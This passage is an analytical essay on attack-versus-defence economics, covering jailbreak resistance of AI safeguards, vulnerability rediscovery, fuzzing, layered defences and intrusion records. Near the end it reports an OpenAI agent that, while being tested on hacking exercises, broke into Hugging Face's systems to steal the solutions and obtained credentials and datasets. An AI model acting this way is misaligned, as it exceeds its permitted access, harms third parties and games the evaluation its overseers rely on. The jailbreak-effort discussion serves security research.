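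But the 40-fold rise comes from two systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies of AISI, the same model whose safeguards took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse took about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. Some recent systems still fall to basic, widely known methods. Models with published weights are even harder to protect, because anyone can download one and cheaply remove its refusal training, and the developer can't repair the downloaded copy. AISI found almost no relation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack (R² = 0.097), and concluded that safeguards are strong mainly where a company has put effort into them.

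The figures from 2026 do not continue the rise. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the safeguards against cyberattacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. The earlier seven-hour figure came from biological tests, so the two are not directly comparable. For the later GPT-5.6 there is only a second-hand account. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a post by the security company Penligent, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. In February 2026 AISI also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the work, hours of expert time will become a poor measure of the cost of an attack.

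### Whether someone always finds the gap

Given these results, it is reasonable to expect that someone will be able to break any safeguard. The one apparent exception is the final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, for which nobody found a universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours. But nobody had found one in the bounty programme for their third system either, and experts outside the programme then broke that system, though only with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence of safety, as is a failed attack on a Go program.

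A particular attacker may not find a weakness even if it can be found. Increasing the time needed to find one from 10 minutes to 7 hours may stop someone who gives up after an afternoon. For an organisation, the increase is trivial, since 7 hours of expert work costs $3,500 even at $500 an hour.

Bans could add much more protection than the extra hours do. The testers of the final system made about 114 attempts an hour, so the 30 hours spent on its one high-risk vulnerability correspond to about 3,400 attempts. If each attempt carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a ban, a tester would have about a 3% chance of making them all without being banned. At 1 in 10,000, the chance would be about 71%. The benefit depends on how often companies notice the attempts and on whether banned people can open new accounts. Anthropic's bounties and public challenge did not measure this.

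There is less evidence for quick repair. Anthropic did not try it during the challenge. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's attack, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. According to Penligent's account of GPT-5.6, OpenAI fixed the particular holes that AISI reported in each round, but AISI kept finding others. This resembles the nine rounds of training with KataGo.

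A company also has to fix a flaw before the attacker has finished using it. Someone who needs answers to forty questions could collect them in a day, so a fix the next morning would be too late. To respond faster, the company has to notice the jailbreak while it is in use, which is hard because a successful jailbreak is one the classifiers missed at the time. Fixes work better against methods that spread from a few skilled people to many unskilled ones, because a fix can make a published method useless before most of them have tried it.

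AISI claims only a modest benefit from safeguards. It expects the cost of building a model with any given dangerous ability to keep falling, until some such models have no safeguards. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay that point, giving governments and companies time to prepare. The delay is useful even if every safeguard eventually fails, but it does much less to stop a capable group that wants one weapon now.

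### Unequal standards for attacks and defences

The published record may also make defences look worse than they are. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that an attack paper succeeds if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to hold across many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the system slower or less useful. For example, Zhang notes that one class of attacks, which reconstruct private training data, works best when the system processes one record at a time. This is rare in practice, but a defence has to work under realistic conditions.

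Zhang counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. Among 21 further surveys, those for which Zhang could calculate a ratio cited an average of 2.15 attack papers for each defence paper. Three of four surveys on language models cited more attacks than defences, but a review of jailbreak safeguards cited 58 defences and 35 attacks. These counts measure what reviewers chose to cite, so they can't show that anyone held a good defence paper to an unfair standard. Companies also keep many of their defences secret, so the literature would lean towards attacks even if every paper were judged fairly. Zhang accepts that a young field may need to map the threats first, and that the shortage may be in deploying known defences.

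The inequality between attackers and defenders is partly inherent in the problem. Where the harm is a threshold loss, a reviewer is right to ask for more than a list of attacks that the defence survived. But this standard becomes misleading when readers treat every break as equally serious. A break that took 10 minutes with a public method and one that took 100 hours both count as one success for the attacker, although far more people could repeat the first.

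The conditions of a test can also favour the defence. Anthropic chose the questions, prizes and grading for its own bounties, and it paid testers once their answers reached half detail, so they had little reason to look for anything stronger. Cunningham and colleagues partly avoid this problem by reporting the number of attempts and the hours behind each vulnerability. A later attack can then correct the estimate of the effort needed to break the system, whereas a single success would refute a bare claim of robustness.

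## Records of software vulnerabilities

Anthropic's testers attacked a language model's safeguards for a few thousand hours, whereas programmers, criminals and spies have spent more than twenty years searching some ordinary software for flaws. Public databases list many of the flaws they found. The models of the race between attackers and defenders do not determine how many flaws a well-tested program still contains or how often two searchers find the same one, so both have to be measured.

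Vulnerability databases record a flaw only after somebody has found it and told the developers or the public. They therefore omit flaws that nobody has found and flaws that a spy agency has found and kept secret. These two kinds are the most useful to an attacker, and researchers have to estimate them from the recorded flaws.

### Whether old code runs out of flaws

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla doubted that finding and fixing flaws makes software much better. He examined four operating systems and found that the rate of discovery fell in only one. From his data, he could not rule out that people go on finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years. If they do, the program has so many flaws that repairs hardly reduce the number.

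In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) thought an earlier study's data were too poor to settle whether software becomes more secure with age, because its database did not reliably record when each flaw had entered the code. Instead, they studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first and publish every change they make. They collected 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and traced each one to the release where it first appeared.

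Of the 140 flaws, 87 (62%) were already in the 1998 release. This is about the share expected if old and new code were equally prone to flaws, because at least 61% of the lines in the last release had not changed since the first. Half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years to be found. But reports of old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a drop that chance alone would produce only about once in 500 such studies.

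Ozment and Schechter then tried seven standard models of how software failures become less frequent over time. Only Musa's Logarithmic model fitted acceptably. Under that model, the estimated rate of discovery fell from one old flaw every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end, by which time people had found an estimated 67.6% of the old flaws.

By that estimate, about 42 old flaws were left. The model itself is less encouraging, because it sets no limit on the number of flaws. In the long run the rate of finds falls in proportion to 1/t, as in Anderson's formula for bugs of differing difficulty, so the total keeps growing, though more and more slowly. At the fitted rates, the model predicts about 260 further finds in the old code over the next hundred years. A real program can't contain an unlimited number of flaws, but seven and a half years of reports are too few to show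 whether the flaws were running out or only getting harder to find.

Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, with 263 flaws in OpenBSD and 1,630 in the web browser Firefox. They concluded that both programs had become more secure with age, but that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. They also found almost ten times as many flaws per line in Firefox as in OpenBSD. The conclusion that security improved with age may be biased, because a count of the flaws in a release includes only those found so far. The newest releases have had the least time for flaws to be found, so the count tends to fall towards the end of the record whether or not the software has become more secure.

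### Counts that follow the searchers

The number of reports also depends on how many people are looking. Ozment and Schechter wanted to divide the number of vulnerabilities found by the effort behind them, but the reports did not record how many people had searched, for how long or how skilfully. The number of reports would have fallen in the same way if researchers had lost interest in code from 1998.

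Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, looked for diminishing returns in 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and in smaller sets for two web servers. If flaws were becoming scarce, fixes should have become less frequent. For Mozilla, they found that the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. This could mean that more people produce more fixes, or that more reports bring in more people. In either case, the number of fixes is a poor measure of how many flaws remain.

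OpenSSL, the encryption library, is a clearer case. Its developers had few resources and reported few flaws until the disclosure of Heartbleed in April 2014. According to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), by the end of 2016 they were changing the code three times as often and had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. The older code had not become worse, and the paper concludes that a short list of known flaws may only mean that nobody has searched very hard.

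### How long a secret flaw lasts

The best public evidence on secretly held flaws comes from 207 exploits that a private research group developed between 2002 and 2016. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) presents a study of them by Ablon and Andy Bogart at RAND, who call the group BUSBY and treat it as a stand-in for a state's hackers. Because BUSBY had kept the flaws secret, Ablon and Bogart could check which ones had since become public.

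Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so averaging only the finished lifetimes would have given too low a figure. Ablon and Bogart used a method from medical research, which counts a patient who is still alive as having survived at least until the study ended. A quarter of the flaws became public within about 18 months of BUSBY finding them, a quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years, and the average life was 6.9 years. The Intercept (2017) reported that severe flaws did not become public sooner than minor ones. Ablon found no significant differences between types of flaw either, but thought this was probably because she had too few flaws.

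Ablon and Bogart measured the rediscovery rate by dividing the 14 years into equal intervals and counting what share of BUSBY's secret flaws other people found and published in each one. They removed those flaws before counting the next interval. The median share was 5.7% for intervals of a year and 0.87% for intervals of 90 days. Over the whole 14 years, the share was 40%, although BUSBY found many of its flaws late in the period, so other people had less time to find them.

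These figures do not fit together well. If flaws with an average life of 6.9 years died at a constant rate, about 13.5% would die each year, not 5.7%. A quarter of them dying within 18 months implies about 17% a year at the start. Part of the difference is probably because Ablon and Bogart took the median interval, which gives little weight to the years when many flaws became public at once. Some flaws may also have become public in other ways, for example because BUSBY released them. A post on the site of BASIC, a security think tank, objects that 5.7% looks too low and that some of the dates relied on people's memories. The post is weak evidence, but the lifetimes in Ablon's data also suggest that the figure is too low.

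### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public records instead. When two people report the same flaw, developers usually mark the second report as a duplicate or credit both finders. Herr and colleagues collected 2,679 records, nearly all for flaws rated high or critical, and calculated the share of flaws that at least two independent parties had reported.

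| Program | Years | Flaws | Flaws reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (web browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone software) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Herr and colleagues had published higher figures for Chrome and Firefox three months earlier. They had taken the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's records at face value, but Google's testing system had generated many of the duplicates automatically, and others were repeat reports from the same person. After checking by hand, they lowered both rates by about three percentage points.

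The corrected rates are more likely to be too low than too high. Once a fix is out, nobody has much reason to report the same flaw again, so Herr and colleagues could see only the rediscoveries made between the first report and the fix, a period that can be as short as a week in open-source projects. Developers' records also omit some finders. Two parties found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records list only one. Apple, Microsoft and Cisco provided no data.

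The gap between the two studies is much wider than the gap between 5.7% and 12.7%, because those figures cover different lengths of time. Other people reported 6.9% of Chrome's flaws and 13.9% of Android's within a month of the first report. The comparable figure for BUSBY's flaws was 0.87% in three months.

Much of this gap probably comes from the kinds of flaws in each sample. Flaws that are easy to find are more likely to enter a public record and more likely to be found again, so public records over-represent them. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that hunters rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe flaws but 28.1% of those one grade below. BUSBY chose flaws that were worth building an exploit for and may have looked where few others did.

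The two studies also counted different pairs of searchers. In Herr and colleagues' data, both finders were willing to report what they found, and they often used the same tools. One of them could be Google, if its automatic tester and an outsider found the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart compared one secretive group with everyone who publishes the flaws they find.

A government deciding whether to disclose a flaw wants to know how often a rival state finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, pointed out that Ablon and Bogart did not measure this. Their rediscovery rate might overstate the danger, because rival agencies have different targets and may search different software. It also leaves out theft. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Herr and colleagues note that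 someone else had already found one of the five serious flaws in the leak. They advise against treating that as a rediscovery rate of 20%, since nobody outside the agency knows how many other flaws it held.

### What the rate means for a stock of secret flaws

Suppose an attacker has ten secret flaws, never finds another, and needs only one that works. Suppose also that other people find each flaw independently, at the same rate every year, and that developers fix it as soon as it is found.

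| Share of secret flaws that others find each year | Time until half of them are useless | Chance that at least one of ten still works after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon) | 12 years | more than 99.9% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, all programs) | 5 years | 95% |
| 21.9% (Herr and colleagues, Android) | 3 years | 59% |

Even at the highest of these rates, an attacker who stopped searching would probably still have a way in after ten years. At any of these rates, finding and fixing one flaw will seldom leave an attacker without a way in. Under threshold loss, the defender gains much more from a change that removes a whole class of flaws or makes every flaw harder to use.

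Ablon gave two explanations for a low rediscovery rate. Flaws may be plentiful, in which case fixing one does little because an attacker can easily find another, or they may be scarce but very hard to find, in which case fixing one may remove a large part of what the attacker has. Defenders can't tell which is true from the rediscovery rate alone, because it depends on how much of the pool of flaws the other side has searched.

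Losing flaws costs attackers money. A RAND study of a US cyber weapons programme estimated the cost of keeping at least five weapons working at $125 million to $375 million over five years, or about $5 million to $15 million a year for each working weapon. A state can afford this, but few criminals could.

### The price of the next flaw

Developers now find many flaws by fuzzing, which means automatically testing software with random inputs, as Claude did with lean-zip. Google has run fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016. By early 2020 the fuzzers had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in more than 160 open-source projects.

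Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, asked how the number of finds grows with the number of machines. They ran two widely used fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, collecting more than four years of processor time. They found two rules:

- Finding the same flaws twice as fast takes twice as many machines.
- Finding more new flaws in the same time takes exponentially more machines. Each doubling adds about the same number of finds, so if the first doubling turns up one extra flaw, ten extra flaws take about 1,000 times as many machines.

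The second rule follows if flaws are spread evenly over a wide range of difficulty, as in the model behind Anderson's K/t, because each tenfold increase in testing then finds roughly the same number of new flaws. Other researchers have seen the same slowing in how much of a program's code a fuzzer reaches. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which this coverage grew roughly with the logarithm of time.

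In an example from Böhme and Falk, Google has stopped finding bugs by fuzzing with 25,000 machines. It then uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five new critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker who runs the same fuzzer on the repaired software with 250 million machines finds at most five more in a month. Böhme and Falk put the attacker's chance of finding one with 5 million machines at about 15% or less, which looks too low. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is about 15% of a hundredfold increase, so it should yield about 15% of the five bugs, or 0.75 on average. That would make the chance of finding at least one about 53%.

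The rule makes the last flaws more expensive to find for both sides. Google has to pay for a hundred times as many machines to find its next five bugs, and an attacker who wants five more after that must pay for a hundred times as many again. Attackers with much less computing power than the defender are very unlikely to find any. If bugs are spread evenly over a wide range of difficulty, an attacker with 25,000 machines, 1% of what Google used, would have about a 1% chance of finding one in a month. A state that can match the defender's spending still has a fair chance, and under threshold loss it needs to find only one.

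Böhme and Falk estimated the effect of adding machines by dividing the times from their existing runs, most of them six hours long, by 2, 4, 8 and so on. This assumes that doubling the machines halves the time, which they acknowledge is optimistic because real machines waste some effort on coordination. The rule also holds only while the attacker uses the same fuzzer. A flattening curve shows that one method is running out of flaws it can reach, and another method may reach flaws that the fuzzer almost never triggers.

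### Firefox in 2026

AI models that read source code are such a method. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026) explains that some parts of a browser are harder to fuzz than others. Expert researchers can find flaws in the harder parts by reasoning about the code, but they are few and the work is slow. In February the Firefox team began using Anthropic's models to do this work. Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148. An early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 more, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150.

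Shi and colleagues collected 1,630 Firefox flaws over nine years, or about 180 a year. One evaluation of one model found 271, about as many as people had previously reported in a year and a half. The comparison is rough, because Mozilla may not count flaws as Shi and colleagues did. A reader who commented on Schneier's blog noted that the security notes for Firefox 150 credited only three flaws to Claude, and rated only one of those as high. That does not prove the count of 271 wrong, since developers sometimes bundle many flaws into one entry. But the 271 flaws are not 271 separate ways into a computer, because Firefox runs each website in a closed-off process, and an attacker usually has to combine a flaw in the page-drawing code with another that lets him out of that process.

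Firefox was probably becoming more secure with age, as Shi and colleagues had judged, but the flaws found in 2026 are strong evidence that it still contained hundreds after years of fuzzing, bounties and expert review. AI models also found decades-old flaws that year in OpenBSD and in FFmpeg, a widely used video library that Böhme and Falk had included in their fuzzing experiments. The falling rate that Ozment and Schechter reported was real, but it did not mean that OpenBSD was nearly free of flaws.

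Mozilla argues that, until now, attackers had the advantage because they could spend months of expert work on finding one flaw that the defenders' tools had missed. In its view, if a machine can find every flaw that an expert can, everyone can find flaws with little effort, and defenders can remove them. Mozilla has seen no type of flaw that people can find and the model can't, and no flaw found by the model that an elite researcher could not have found. It concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can at last find them all.

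An unchanging program certainly has a finite number of flaws, but that does not show how many are left. Mozilla's two observations do not show this either, because they concern the kinds of flaws, not their number. The first round found 22 flaws in Firefox and a later round found 271, so anyone who had judged Firefox by the first round would have thought it had far fewer flaws than it did.

Mozilla could test its claim by having a different or later model search the same code without access to the first model's findings. Suppose the second search found 100 flaws. If 90 of them were among the first 271, the first search probably caught about 90% of the flaws, which puts the total at about 301, including about 30 that the first search missed. If only 30 of the 100 were among the first 271, the total would be about 900. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking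 a catch and counting the marked fish in the next one. Herr and colleagues suggested that rediscovery rates might help estimate the density of flaws in software.

Such an estimate is still likely to be too low, because two similar models will find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. A search by people, or by a model trained in another way, would be a better check. The clearest evidence for Mozilla's claim would be successively stronger models finding fewer and fewer flaws in the repaired code. If the next model found another few hundred flaws, that would count heavily against the claim.

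New code is the other difficulty, because Firefox changes with every release and Shi and colleagues found no general improvement in how safely developers write it. Mozilla worries that, as AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and the number of flaws may grow as fast as the ability to find them. In the models of the race, defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers add them.

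### Getting the fix to users first

Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favours defenders if they can repair the flaws and get the repairs to users quickly. A fix protects only the people who install it, and it can increase the danger for everyone else because an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. These users are also at risk under Böhme and Falk's first rule, because finding a flaw again takes little effort for anyone with the same tools.

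Developers release fixes much faster for some products than for others. RAND's cost study found that minor updates came out every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. A flaw found in a control system just after one regular update may therefore go unfixed for six months, until the next. Attackers rarely need that long to build an exploit. Ablon found that BUSBY's developers built more than 70% of theirs in 31 days or less.

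Users also delay installing fixes. Suppose half of the remaining users install a fix each week. About 5% are still exposed after 31 days, when the exploit is ready. If half of them instead take 60 days to install it, about 70% are still exposed at that point. A criminal who steals a little from each victim would lose nearly all his income in the first case, but a spy who wants one particular computer cares only whether its owner is among the 5%.

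It is hard to measure how quickly attackers use newly published flaws, or how many they ever use. Shi and colleagues list six dates in the life of a flaw: when it enters a release, when someone finds it, when an attacker first uses it, when it becomes public, when the fix comes out, and when a given user installs the fix. Developers usually publish the dates when the flaw became public and when the fix came out. Researchers can often work out when the flaw entered a release from the history of the code, while only users know when they installed the fix. The date of the first attack is generally missing, because defenders often notice an attack long afterwards, if at all.

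Because attacks may go unseen, any published share of exploited flaws is a minimum, and any published delay before the first attack is a maximum for the flaws it covers. Attackers also have no use for many flaws. Ablon noted that BUSBY had not exploited all the flaws it had. A defender with limited staff can reasonably repair the flaws under attack first, but if an opponent is keeping a secret flaw for one valuable target, a list of known attacks does not help until someone catches him using it.

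## Field records of layered defences: network intrusions and missile interception

A secret flaw in one program usually gets an attacker past only the first barrier. Inside a company's network, the attacker still has to find the right machine, get permission to use it and leave with the data, and the defenders may notice at any step. An incoming missile also has to get past several kinds of interceptor. Records of real attacks are therefore evidence of what happens when an attacker has to get past more than one defence.

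### One sign of the intruder

Bejtlich's "intruder's dilemma" is that defenders need to detect only one sign of an intruder to start a response. He thought this applied even to a single computer, because a break-in leaves several kinds of trace. The chance of discovery then rises as the intruder moves to more machines, so the largest break-ins are the most likely to be discovered.

The formula for repeated tries now favours the defender. If each of the intruder's actions has a 1% chance of raising an alarm that somebody acts on, the chance of catching him is 63% after 100 actions and 95% after 300. He recovers some of the advantage if he can start again after each discovery. If 5% of his campaigns escape notice, ten campaigns give him a 40% chance of completing at least one.

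Bejtlich added that detection depends on how much the security team can see, which is often outside its control because other departments own the computers. Signs of an intrusion also have to stand out from normal activity. If a monitoring program checks 10 million events a day and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000, the staff receive 1,000 false alarms a day. They can make the program less sensitive, but it will then miss more intruders.

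### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a network has three layers of defence, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, 0.1% of attacks pass all three. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent tries still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A fourth layer of the same quality cuts that to about 10%.

The result is very different if a shared weakness lets 1% of attacks pass every layer, even though each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall.

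| Layers | Attacks that pass if the layers are independent | Chance of a success in 1,000 tries | Attacks that pass if the layers share a 1% weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | nearly 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | nearly 100% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 63% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 10% | 1.007% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1.000% |

With the shared weakness, the attack success rate never falls below 1% however many layers the defender adds, and at least one of 1,000 random tries will almost always succeed. An attacker who knows about the weakness needs only one try. A mediocre layer that fails for a different reason helps more than another good copy of an existing layer. A new layer that stops half of all attacks, including half of those that exploit the shared weakness, cuts the rate from 1% to 0.5%.

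Stolen passwords are probably the most common shared weakness in real networks. Firewalls, antivirus software and file-access rules all treat an intruder who logs in with a valid password as an employee. *Nowhere, man* (2026), a review by the security company Sophos of 661 cases it had handled, found that 67% of the intrusions began with a compromised identity, such as a stolen or guessed password. In 59% of cases, investigators noted a lack of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity and so can stop an intruder who has only the password.

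The same review gives a reason for caution in using field records to judge strong defences. Where Sophos could confirm which software flaw the attackers had used, the median flaw had been public, with a fix or a warning from the vendor, for 322 days. Most of these victims were far from 99.9% secure, so the attackers did not need to look for the last gaps.

### Many attackers who each try something different

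Attacking the same target a million times with the same malicious program is currently little better than attacking it once, because defences that stop one copy will also stop the rest. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a paper for the 2026 Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, Lohn (2026) asked what would change if AI made every attempt different.

Let p be the chance that one layer fails to stop an attempt, n the number of layers and N the number of attempts. The chance of at least one breach is then

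1 - (1 - p^n)^N

When the chance of a breach is small, it is close to N × p^n, for N attempts against n layers that each fail with probability p. The risk grows in proportion to the number of attempts, but each extra layer multiplies it by p, so a few layers can offset a large increase in attempts. In one of Lohn's examples, ten layers that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of a breach by five attackers to 0.1%. By the same formula, keeping it to 0.1% against a million attackers takes 25 layers. Lohn treats all the layers as equally good, which is cautious, because a mixture of strong and weak layers with the same average failure rate stops more attacks.

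Lohn also modelled layers that only delay the attacker, giving the defenders time to detect him. If he needs as long to get past a layer as the defenders need, on average, to detect him there, he passes each layer undetected 37% of the time. About 21 such layers keep the chance that any of a million attempts succeeds to 0.1%, and 35 do the same for a trillion. If both sides become twice as fast, each attempt is as likely to succeed as before, but the attacker can make twice as many, so the defender needs one more layer. If only the attacker becomes twice as fast, the defender needs twice as many layers.

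In the third model, attackers learn, so a layer that an attacker has broken stays broken for him until the defenders detect him and repair everything. In Lohn's example, there are 100,000 attackers and 15 layers. Each layer takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and each attempt carries a 5% chance of detection. He puts the chance of at least one breach below 5%.

That figure is much too low because it assumes that every attacker fails the average number of times. Some attackers are lucky and break a layer at the first or second attempt, and among 100,000 they determine the result. The formula for a searcher whom the defender may shut out, p / (p + (1 - p)d), accounts for luck. It gives an attacker a 51% chance of passing one of these layers undetected and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing all 15. On average, four or five of the 100,000 would succeed, and the chance of at least one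 breach is about 99%. With 22 layers, that chance falls back below 5%, so Lohn's broader conclusion still holds.

Independence between the layers matters far more. If 1% of the varied attempts exploit a weakness that all the layers share, an attacker has a 50% chance of a breach after 69 attempts, whether there are 15 layers or 1,500. Lohn presents the models as simplifications meant to start a debate. He also notes that each extra defence may slow people's work, annoy them or cost money, so a real company may not be able to run 25 of them.

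### A contest between AI agents

Few experiments have let AI systems attack and defend the same kind of machine at once. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training site for hackers. In each match, two teams received identical machines with built-in vulnerabilities and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other team's. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent, both running on Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full control of its machine, while the attacking agent knew only the other machine's network address.

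| Result | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Repaired at least one vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% |
| Repaired one and kept every service running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Repaired one, kept every service running and kept the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% |

On the simplest measure, the defenders did significantly better than the attackers. That advantage disappeared when the defenders also had to keep the services running, because the defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the vulnerability and broke something. The models of the race mostly leave out the damage that closing gaps can do.

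The evidence for the near-parity that Balassone and colleagues report is thin. The success rate for breaking in was 4.3 points higher than the rate for repairing a machine without breaking it, but with so few matches the true difference could be anywhere from 22 points in the attackers' favour to 14 in the defenders'. Only seven of the 33 machines that nobody broke into had been both repaired and kept fully running, so most survived because the attacking agent made no progress in 15 minutes. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. The two lead researchers also work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software, and they recommend that defenders adopt tools of this kind.

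### How long intruders stay hidden

The best-known measure of defenders' performance outside the laboratory is *dwell time*, the number of days between a break-in and its detection. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, has published it for years. The median was 416 days around 2010, according to TechTarget's *News brief*, and had fallen to 11 by 2024. It rose to 14 days in investigations during 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026).

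The long fall shows that defenders have become better at spotting intruders, but part of it comes from ransomware groups, which lock a company's files and have to announce themselves to demand payment. In ransomware cases, the attackers were the first to tell the victim 44% of the time. Across all of Mandiant's cases in 2025, the victim found the first evidence itself in 52%, an outsider gave the warning in 34%, and the attacker did in 14%. So in nearly half of these intrusions, the defender had failed to notice the single sign that would have been enough to reveal the attacker.

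The more important comparison is between the time to detection and the time the intruder needs.

| Event | Typical time after the break-in | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The first intruder passes access to a second group, in cases where this happens | 22 seconds | Mandiant |
| The intruder goes for the server that controls accounts and permissions | 3.4 hours | Sophos |
| The intruder copies data out | 79 hours | Sophos |
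| Detection, where Sophos was already monitoring the network | 2 days | Sophos |
| Detection, where the victim called Sophos in | 5 days | Sophos |
| Detection by the victim's own staff | about 9 days | Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) |
| Detection through a warning from outside | 25 days | Help Net Security |
| Detection of spies, and of North Koreans posing as remote IT staff | 122 days | Mandiant |

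In the Sophos cases, the data typically left the network less than two hours before somebody detected the attack. Bejtlich's principle held, since the intruders gave themselves away, but the defenders caught them just after the theft. A response two hours late may do little for a company whose files have been stolen, but it can still help a great deal against ransomware if staff cut off the remaining machines before the attackers lock them. Attackers seem to know this, because they launched 88% of the ransomware outside business hours.

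Mandiant found that spies seeking long-term access were hiding in network devices and in the software that runs virtual machines, where the usual monitoring programs can't run. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a hidden access program that runs on these systems, lasted 393 days on average. Many companies delete their activity logs after 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, they can no longer tell how he got in or what he took.

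These figures come from companies that sell detection and cover those companies' customers. Of the 661 cases Sophos chose, 84% came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees and 69% from networks it already monitored, which probably explains much of the difference from Mandiant's median. The figures also leave out intrusions that nobody has found. If defenders detect 60 of every 100 break-ins and never detect the other 40, the published median is the time to the 30th detection, but the true median is the time to the 50th, which could be many weeks later.

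Counts of stopped attacks have the opposite fault. A firewall may reject a million automated probes a day, nearly all from programs that scan every address on the internet. If one serious attacker gets in that day, the company can still claim to have blocked 99.9999% of attacks. Without an agreed definition of an attempt, nobody can measure a real network on the same scale as the filter or the guarded building.

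### The intrusion at Hugging Face

One recent intrusion is unusually well documented. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, found that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems over a weekend. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction. OpenAI had been testing the agent's hacking skills on a standard set of exercises. The agent apparently guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and it broke in to steal them instead of solving the exercises.

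The investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) does not say how many of them failed, so the success rate per try can't be calculated. The record illustrates the intruder's dilemma, because an intruder who takes so many actions is likely to be noticed. Even if each action had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing attention, the chance of detection over 17,600 actions would be about 83%.

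Hugging Face used a language model to sort its security alerts and detected the break-in from a combination of several signals. By then the attacking agent had reached several groups of internal machines and obtained some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that the agent had tampered with its public models and data. It later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that somebody could have acted on the warning sooner.

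### What an intruder has to achieve

A break-in is only the start of most attacks, and some goals are much harder to reach than others. Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University builds on this point in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Belfer Center, 2017). She measures the balance between attack and defence by comparing each side's gains from an operation, minus its costs. On that measure, the balance in computer conflict depends on the particular operation and opponents.

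Slayton accepts that complicated software favours the attacker in principle, since a defender is unlikely to find every vulnerability first. But she argues that organisations can make up for this by checking software for common errors before release, scanning constantly for weaknesses and installing updates promptly. They also have full access to their own systems, which the attacker lacks. In her view, most defences that have failed so far did so because of poor management, and attackers have looked strong because they usually had simple goals, such as copying files.

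Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the program the United States and Israel used to sabotage the centrifuges that enriched uranium in Iran. The attackers had to know how Iran's engineers controlled the pressure in the centrifuges. Much of that kind of knowledge exists only in people's heads, so the attackers needed expensive and risky spying on the ground. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months.

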